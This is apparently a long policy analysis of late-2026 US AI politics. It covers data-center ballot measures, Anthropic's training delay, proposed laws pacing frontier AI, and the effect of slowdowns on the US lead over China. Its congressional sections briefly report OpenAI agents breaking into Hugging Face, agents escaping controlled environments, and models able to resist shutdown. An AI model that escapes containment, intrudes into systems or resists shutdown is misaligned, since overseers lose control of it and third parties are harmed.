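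The victories gave supporters of regulation some experienced allies. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. Some of the winners backed by Leading the Future may disappoint their donors. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and thinks AI "could also destroy our kids".

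A donor who mainly wants to block laws needs fewer allies than one who wants to pass them. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56. But Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI money, and the election gave them some reason to fear voters more.

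### What voters did about data centers

Some Democrats campaigned directly against data centers. Sherrod Brown of Ohio called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won about 50% to 45%. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so we can't separate voters who were thinking about their electricity from those thinking about superintelligence.

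Local ballot measures are a more direct test of what voters wanted, though reports differ on how many there were. The most complete tally, the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counts 41 measures in ten states on November 3, with 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, from a tracker whose results were still incomplete the next morning. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, which is 47 measures, 46 of them decided in favour of limits. The single exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people that rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

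At least six places voted for outright data center bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), though some headlines said that voters had banned data centers everywhere. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed their bans with more than three-quarters of the vote. Other measures were narrower. Many, especially in the Midwest, limited the electricity a center could use, typically to 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

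The reasons people gave were mostly local. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Black-led groups in Memphis had earlier fought pollution from an xAI facility. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, found that worries about electric bills and the power grid were equally common in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. Elsewhere people complained about noise and water. Losing control of frontier AI was not among the main concerns, but it came up in some campaigns. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

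The measures have had little effect so far, though a safety advocate might welcome them whatever their supporters' motives, since frontier training needs large data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would be within the limits many towns had just adopted.

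A town that blocks a data center cannot stop the company from building in another state or renting an existing center to train its next model. The National Law Review advised developers and investors that existing centers would face less new competition and might charge higher rents. Some investors who opposed the ballot measures could therefore profit from them.

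## Anthropic's six-week delay and how much lead a slowdown costs

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

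Anthropic also had public shareholders to consider, having raised about $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record. The delay therefore gives some idea of what a slowdown costs a company, and its length can be compared with estimates of the American lead over China.

### What Anthropic did not stop

Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also kept selling its products. It had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, but was withholding some newer ones from general release until it could detect misuse better. Dozens of technical staff had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

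Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic decides which research qualifies as exempt, and the line is hard to draw because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

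*Same Song, New Ticker*, by the programmer who writes Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights. The piece concluded that something had really moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic lets them see enough. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the labs promised.

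Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. MSCI added the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

### Five principles for a law

Most of the essay is about legislation. Amodei wants Congress to require five things of every frontier company:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before selling it. It also discloses serious incidents.
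2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** A company admits outside evaluators of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
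5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three would probably reduce the lead over China only slightly. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that safety testing costs about 1% as much as training a model. That estimate included a tenfold increase that people at AI labs had suggested to cover staff, complexity and delay.

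The fourth and fifth principles would directly cause delay. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent AI from building its successor, and that successor from building another, before people have studied either one. He would still let AI write code and filter data for the next generation of models, as it already does.

The fifth principle could produce a freeze if no company met the standard. Amodei presumably expects companies to meet it, since he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators may approve unsafe ones and companies will carry on "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and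 Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Amodei also said that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the legal research group whose analysis hurt the 2025 moratorium, liked the essay but did not trust the company. He said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's lobbyists later promised to revise the draft. Bullock proposed writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a better test of the company than another essay. Democrats were about to take over Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

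### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

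They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that always gives ten possible next words an equal chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. So a company might stay within the perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, which the other evaluations would have to detect.

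The first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants the law to decide these matters, while OpenAI's proposal relies on shared standards and gives governments no particular role. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

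Both companies want protection from rivals who don't slow down. OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its best models in September had "a real competitive cost", and that it could not know whether other labs followed similar standards. Common standards among American labs would help, but Chinese labs could still ignore them.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If all the leading US labs made no progress for six weeks while China continued at its usual speed, the United States would lose about 12% of a 12-month lead, or 23% of a six-month lead.

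However, only Anthropic delayed its training, so the delay was a bigger risk to its own position than to the country's. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news and commentary. The American lead over China is the lead of the top American lab, so if OpenAI or Google is level with Anthropic, the country loses nothing when Anthropic waits. Anthropic, though, could lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

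Anthropic probably also lost less than six weeks of progress, because research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. If he is roughly right, the delay did very little for safety apart from whatever Anthropic's reassigned staff achieve in those weeks.

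A delay also costs money, but how much depends on when it happens. Dean Ball, the critic of the superintelligence statement, argued in June that labs recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week a lab holds back a finished model reduces that income (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic avoided most of this problem by delaying the start of training. It did face it earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

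A legal waiting period would slow the country more than Anthropic's delay, because it would bind every American lab and apply again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are limited because labs would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using the same group's modelling, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates rely on one group's assumptions, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

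Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. By these estimates, his speed limit would gain much less time than that and still use up much of the lead. If China's progress were unaffected, 126 days would be 35% of a 12-month lead and 69% of a six-month one.

### When slowing the leader slows the follower

All these percentages rest on the assumption that China would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk challenged that assumption in its December 2026 analysis. It estimated that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not quickly follow US advances.

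The larger number starts from the 16-fold American advantage in computing power, which the Institute for Progress estimates should alone give American labs a lead of around 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets China recover about half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks fast-following as a whole helps China a little more than distillation alone, because Chinese labs can also copy proven methods, steal secrets or buy training data once its price has fallen. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly attributes part of China's lag to waiting for American labs' exclusive access to data to end.

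A simple formula shows why this matters. Let L be the American lead in months and d the length of a delay that affects every leading American lab. Let f be the share of China's progress that depends on new American advances. During the delay, American labs stand still and Chinese labs move forward by only d(1 − f) months, so

new lead = L − d(1 − f).

If f is 0, China does not need new American models and closes the gap by a full month for every month of delay. If f is 1, China stops when the United States does. Nobody has measured f, so the values below are assumptions, each applied to a starting US lead of seven months.

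| Length of delay | Lead left if f = 0 | Lead left if f = 0.5 | Lead left if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.6 months | 6.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Six months | 1 month | 4 months | 5.8 months |
| One year | China leads by 5 months | 1 month | 4.6 months |

ChinaTalk's estimates are consistent with more than one value of f. Suppose Chinese labs would be 14 months behind without fast-following, and a six-month American halt cuts that to eight. If fast-following always recovers half the gap, they would end up four months behind, as in the middle column. If it always recovers seven months, they would end up only one month behind, as if f were 0.

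Even in that worse case, China could catch up sooner than it could take the lead, because Chinese labs that had caught up would have no newer American models to follow. They would need about 14 months of their own progress to pass the point where the Americans had stopped. The table's five-month Chinese lead after a year is therefore too pessimistic, unless China needs no help from American advances.

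In the first of two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, the government limits what labs can use, such as computing power or AI that does research. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose part of their lead but not all of it, because each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American labs could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three of the 13 months.

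In the other, labs keep improving their models privately but release them later. Suppose fast-following is worth six months to China and American labs hold each model for an extra six months. Chinese labs then have nothing newer to copy during that time, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. The gap between products on sale would look smaller, which would make the China argument sound more convincing even though it was weaker. Such delays give testers more time but do not slow how fast capabilities grow inside the labs.

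### Could China manage without American models?

Anthropic has reason to believe that Chinese labs depend on the leading US models. Chhabra told the Senate in 2025 that distillation helps Chinese labs stay "right on our heels" even though they have less computing power. If so, a slower Anthropic would give them less to distil, so the company's warnings about copying make its warnings about slowing down less alarming.

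But in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told the House China committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chinese labs have also made real innovations, largely because they are short of chips. DeepSeek, for example, cut the computing and memory that a model needs to process text, and other Chinese labs adopted its method. China is also building up its chip industry. A long American slowdown would give these efforts time to succeed, so f might start high and fall.

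ChinaTalk replies that labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect Chinese labs to find better methods faster. That seems right on average, but one important discovery could let a Chinese lab overtake a leader that has stopped.

American labs are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, they should lengthen the American lead. They would also lower f, because labs that no longer learn from American models aren't slowed when those models arrive late. Each month of delay would then reduce the lead by more.

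### Nobody agrees on the size of the lead

The seven-month figure is an average by the research group Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it is "quite possible" that China has excellent private models too (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

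The measured lead can vary considerably with the dates chosen. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026. If a Chinese lab did so in December, it would be ten months behind counting from February, when Anthropic had the model, or six months behind counting from June, when Anthropic stopped holding it back.

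Comparisons also depend on the task. ChinaTalk says China is closest to the United States in coding agents, while Gradient Flow says the American lead there is large and does not appear to be closing. On one index cited by Freedom Bunker, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A single index is weak evidence, but this result makes it hard to be confident that the United States leads by a year.

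These disagreements matter more for a law than for Anthropic's delay. If a waiting period slowed every American lab by four months and f were one half, the US would lose two months of lead, which is a sixth of a 12-month lead but all of a two-month one. An agency could adjust the wait as better estimates of the lead came in. Amodei's proposal would let the agency lengthen the wait if the lead proved long, but a law should also let it shorten the wait.

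### Too slow or too fast?

Many safety advocates thought Amodei had offered far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's new essay amounted to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the proposals would prevent AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Critics in the industry worried more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

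Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period but wants it longer. His main disagreement with Amodei is about China. He thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and no estimate of the American lead is close to that long. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

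That plan keeps the unilateral pause short to limit how much lead the United States would lose. By the table's figures, a six-month pause for negotiations would leave the United States with a lead of one to 5.8 months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely China is to agree, and Chinese officials have given little sign that they would.

Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason does not apply to a pause that China joins and honors. Mowshowitz asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If he would still oppose one, his disagreement with safety advocates is mostly about whether Anthropic can make AI safe.

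## Congress: the bills to halt advanced AI and the votes they would need

Anthropic's delay was voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want Congress to impose one on every American lab. On September 23, 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department could regulate it. Few Democrats have endorsed the bill. Even after Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, the bill would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and President Trump's veto.

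### What would stop, and until when

The pause would cover AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish figures for their current flagship models, but these are almost certainly over the line too.

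A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than one on intelligence, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But the number of operations is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. DeepSeek's V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, so an American lab that trained as efficiently could keep building models of that standard during the pause. As methods improve, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but it allows training above it to continue and requires developers to test those models and report incidents.

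People could probably keep using today's chatbots. The bill would not automatically prohibit every existing one and would mainly affect the next generation of models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and each advanced model would need approval before deployment.

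According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That gives a great deal of power to the president, who nominates cabinet secretaries and directs their departments. If Congress passed the bill over Trump's veto, he could still shorten the pause by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules. The Senate could reject his nominee for secretary, but that would lengthen the pause. A later president could also prolong it by leaving posts empty.

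Even a willing president would need time to set up a department of AI. The Department of Homeland Security took about three months to start absorbing its agencies after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, and those agencies already existed. A department of AI would have to hire scarce experts and write rules for a technology that nobody has licensed before, so a pause of a year or more seems likely. If the United States leads by seven months and half of China's progress depends on copying American advances, a one-year halt would cut the lead to about one month.

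### Which AI the permanent ban would cover

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders announced the plan on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

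OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If he was right, the first definition might have permanently banned a product already on sale. By September 23, the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

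Removing "match" helps, but the bill's wording doesn't specify which humans the AI must exceed. Models may already beat the average person at most tasks that involve only reading and writing, but a model would have to be far more powerful to beat the best expert in every field. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement was stricter, requiring AI to outperform all humans. Dean Ball objected that a workable definition for that statement would ban useful systems, and his objection is stronger against the bill.

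The bill also has a second definition, which covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is closer to what safety advocates fear, and it would cover a system that excelled at designing viruses even if it did everything else poorly. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, and a company facing a permanent ban would dispute their inference.

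Casar added that the bill would immediately halt some other dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This halt would go much further than the waiting period Amodei wants for recursive self-improvement. It would also be hard to apply, because AI already does much of the coding at the major labs, and the department would have to decide how much human involvement was enough.

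### Prison terms and powers to disconnect

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the penalty would cover reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by people outside companies. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so an executive who ignored a warning from the safety team would face more legal risk than one whose model did something nobody expected.

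Under what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved in a violation. Sanders and Casar may have chosen such severe penalties because fines would do little to deter firms this rich. The threat might also discourage a company from reporting that it had accidentally built something forbidden. The bill would work better if prompt reporting reduced the penalty.

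The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. If it had had this power in July, officials could have ordered OpenAI to disconnect the agents that broke into Hugging Face as soon as officials learned of the attack. With advice from scientists, the department would monitor frontier AI throughout its development and use. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the law.

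### A unilateral pause with an international aim

The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Casar compared this to the international agreements of the Cold War in a television interview (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*).

But the American pause would begin whatever China was doing. In practice, the bill would impose a unilateral freeze that its sponsors hope to make mutual, and the China argument applies in full until Beijing joins. Stopping first might show Beijing that Washington was serious, but it would also give up the most obvious thing Washington could offer in a negotiation, its own restraint. Congress could reduce the risk by setting an end date for the pause that the president could extend only if China had agreed to stop too. The permanent ban on superintelligence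 could remain in either case.

Sanders and Casar were the only members of Congress named in their press release, but they had supporters in the AI industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand AI, but it doesn't address the objections to the bill's definitions.

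### Stopping the buildings instead

Sanders had earlier tried a different way of slowing AI, by stopping the construction of new data centers. On March 25 he introduced Senate bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. His office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

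That description is too strong, because labs could keep training models in existing data centers. But the bill would also ban upgrades to AI data centers. Newer chips can greatly increase a data center's computing power, so this ban would bring the moratorium much closer to a cap on American computing power. Progress would slow but continue, since researchers could still find better ways to use the same chips.

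The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The law would have to address threats to the well-being of working families, to privacy and civil rights, and to "the future of humanity". These conditions reflect the range of people who dislike data centers, and they would make the moratorium hard to end, because a law that prevented loss of control but did nothing for workers would not be enough. Congress could still repeal the moratorium at any time, so the list would mostly be a political promise to each group.

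The halt in the September bill is easier to end because the department has to finish its own work, but Congress does not have to vote again. The bill also targets frontier AI more precisely. Neither bill might cover a bank's data center for its records, but only the first would cover a company's data center for running existing models for customers.

The moratorium could shrink the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that each doubling of relative computing power adds a little over three months of lead, so the United States would lose about that much if its capacity stood still while China's doubled. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez partly addressed this by including a ban on exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI's dangers. The ban would slow China's growth in computing power and keep American companies from simply building abroad. It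 could also cut off allies, who might then buy Chinese chips.

Many members of both parties would find it hard to support a halt to construction because they treat AI leadership as a national goal. In November 2025, the Democratic senators Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen joined the Republicans Tom Cotton, David McCormick and Roger Wicker in sponsoring a resolution that calls AI dominance a national imperative, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The resolution has no legal force, but it shows that senators from both parties were willing to endorse the idea behind the China argument.

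### Bills that test without halting

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing without stopping development. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. That threshold is ten times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill and would exempt Llama 3.1 and, by outside estimates, GPT-4. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

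A company could not deploy a covered system commercially unless it complied with a federal testing program. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes classified evaluations, third-party assessments, and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those real attackers use. The government would report the results to developers and prepare ways to contain dangerous systems. The program would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50.

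The penalty for deploying without complying is at least $1 million a day, which Legisletter thinks gives the bill "real enforcement teeth". But the minimum adds up to $365 million over a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. Courts would have to impose much more than the minimum to deter a large lab that expected a model to earn billions.

The main difference from the Sanders–Casar bill is that Hawley and Blumenthal's would let a lab that cooperates keep training ever larger models. The lab could apparently also use them internally, since the restriction concerns deployment in commerce. Tests before sale would miss dangers that arise earlier, inside the lab.

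Yet their bill would also make the government prepare for stronger action. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. The program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. A Republican senator has thus proposed studying whether the government should take over AI projects, a step in some ways more radical than pausing them. The bill postpones that decision until officials have test results, which makes it easier for members who are worried but unsure to support it.

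The other main alternative is Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. None of these would require a company to halt a training run, even if its own risk report were alarming.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, would fund research into whether AI might become a "creature" with its own objectives, which interests him more than how people might misuse it, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after reports of agents escaping controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Those reports give members of both parties a concrete reason to support testing without first settling the argument about China.

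### Where members stand

| Member | What they have proposed or said |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) | Sponsors the superintelligence ban, the pause and the data-center moratorium |
| Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) | Sponsors the ban and pause in the House |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat, Arizona) | Wants Congress to pause advanced AI urgently and ban superintelligence |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Maryland) | Asked Trump to consider a mutual pause; wants limits on AI and data centers |
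| Chuck Schumer (Democrat, New York) | Wants stricter chip controls on China |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Wants mandatory testing |
| Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) | Wants mandatory testing; opposed the moratorium on state AI laws |
| Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) | Wants to beat China before regulating AI safety |
| Mike Johnson (Republican, Louisiana) | Opposes a moratorium on AI; thinks companies can regulate themselves |

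Democrats disagree mainly about whether the United States should stop before China does. Sanders, Casar and Ansari would not wait for China, and Ro Khanna wants a full pause on self-improving AI. Van Hollen's letter made any pause part of a negotiation with Xi, and Democrats such as Coons emphasize American leadership. A senator could combine versions of these views by wanting the United States to lead, seeking a deal with China and supporting a pause only if the deal succeeded.

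Republicans disagree about whether the federal government should constrain American companies at all. Hawley's bill would make them submit to tests, and one of Tennessee's two Republican senators has signed on to it. Cruz and Johnson think such rules could be a handicap in the AI race. Hawley distrusts the companies enough that he might support stronger limits, but his bill falls far short of the Sanders–Casar pause.

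Cruz's position has mattered more than most because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which received both the data-center moratorium and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and a chair can leave a bill without a hearing or a vote. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a signer of Van Hollen's letter, is likely to replace him in January. These bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar could then tighten their definitions.

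### What Schumer's victory changes

Van Hollen might have given AI more prominence as Senate majority leader. He challenged Schumer after the midterms on a platform that included limits on data centers and AI, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Van Hollen, whom Sanders supported for leader, also wanted to consider changing Senate rules to help Democrats pass their main priorities.

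On December 1, Schumer beat Van Hollen 38 to 12 in the leadership vote, and the other six Democrats voted for someone else or did not vote, Scripps News reported in *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. The result is a poor measure of support for slowing AI. Van Hollen campaigned mostly on changing how the party governs, and he also emphasized health care and food assistance. Seventeen senators, including Van Hollen, had signed his September letter on AI, five more than voted for him. A few signers may be leaving the Senate, but some who wanted talks on a pause probably still preferred Schumer as leader.

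The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor. After his reelection as leader, Schumer said that Democrats would bring up legislation on "costs, chaos, corruption" (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). AI could fit under costs because of electricity costs, or under corruption because of the industry's campaign money, but neither would require a freeze. Van Hollen promised to work with Schumer, and CBS News thought that Van Hollen's campaign might encourage Schumer to take up some of the left's priorities. Limits on data centers would be the easiest of Van Hollen's AI proposals to adopt, since they are popular with voters in both parties.

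Schumer also has to protect new senators who represent Republican-leaning states. Democrats gained nine seats, including ones in South Carolina, Mississippi, Texas and Alaska. Several of the new senators are moderates, and a vote to halt American AI while China continued would give their opponents an easy attack ad.

### Counting to 60 and to 67

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting independents who side with them, and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

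| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is the least realistic assumption in the table. In the House, 41 Democrats could vote no and a bill would still pass without Republicans. In the Senate, supporters would need one more Republican for each Democrat who votes no. If ten Democratic senators voted against a pause, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate and 21 to override a veto.

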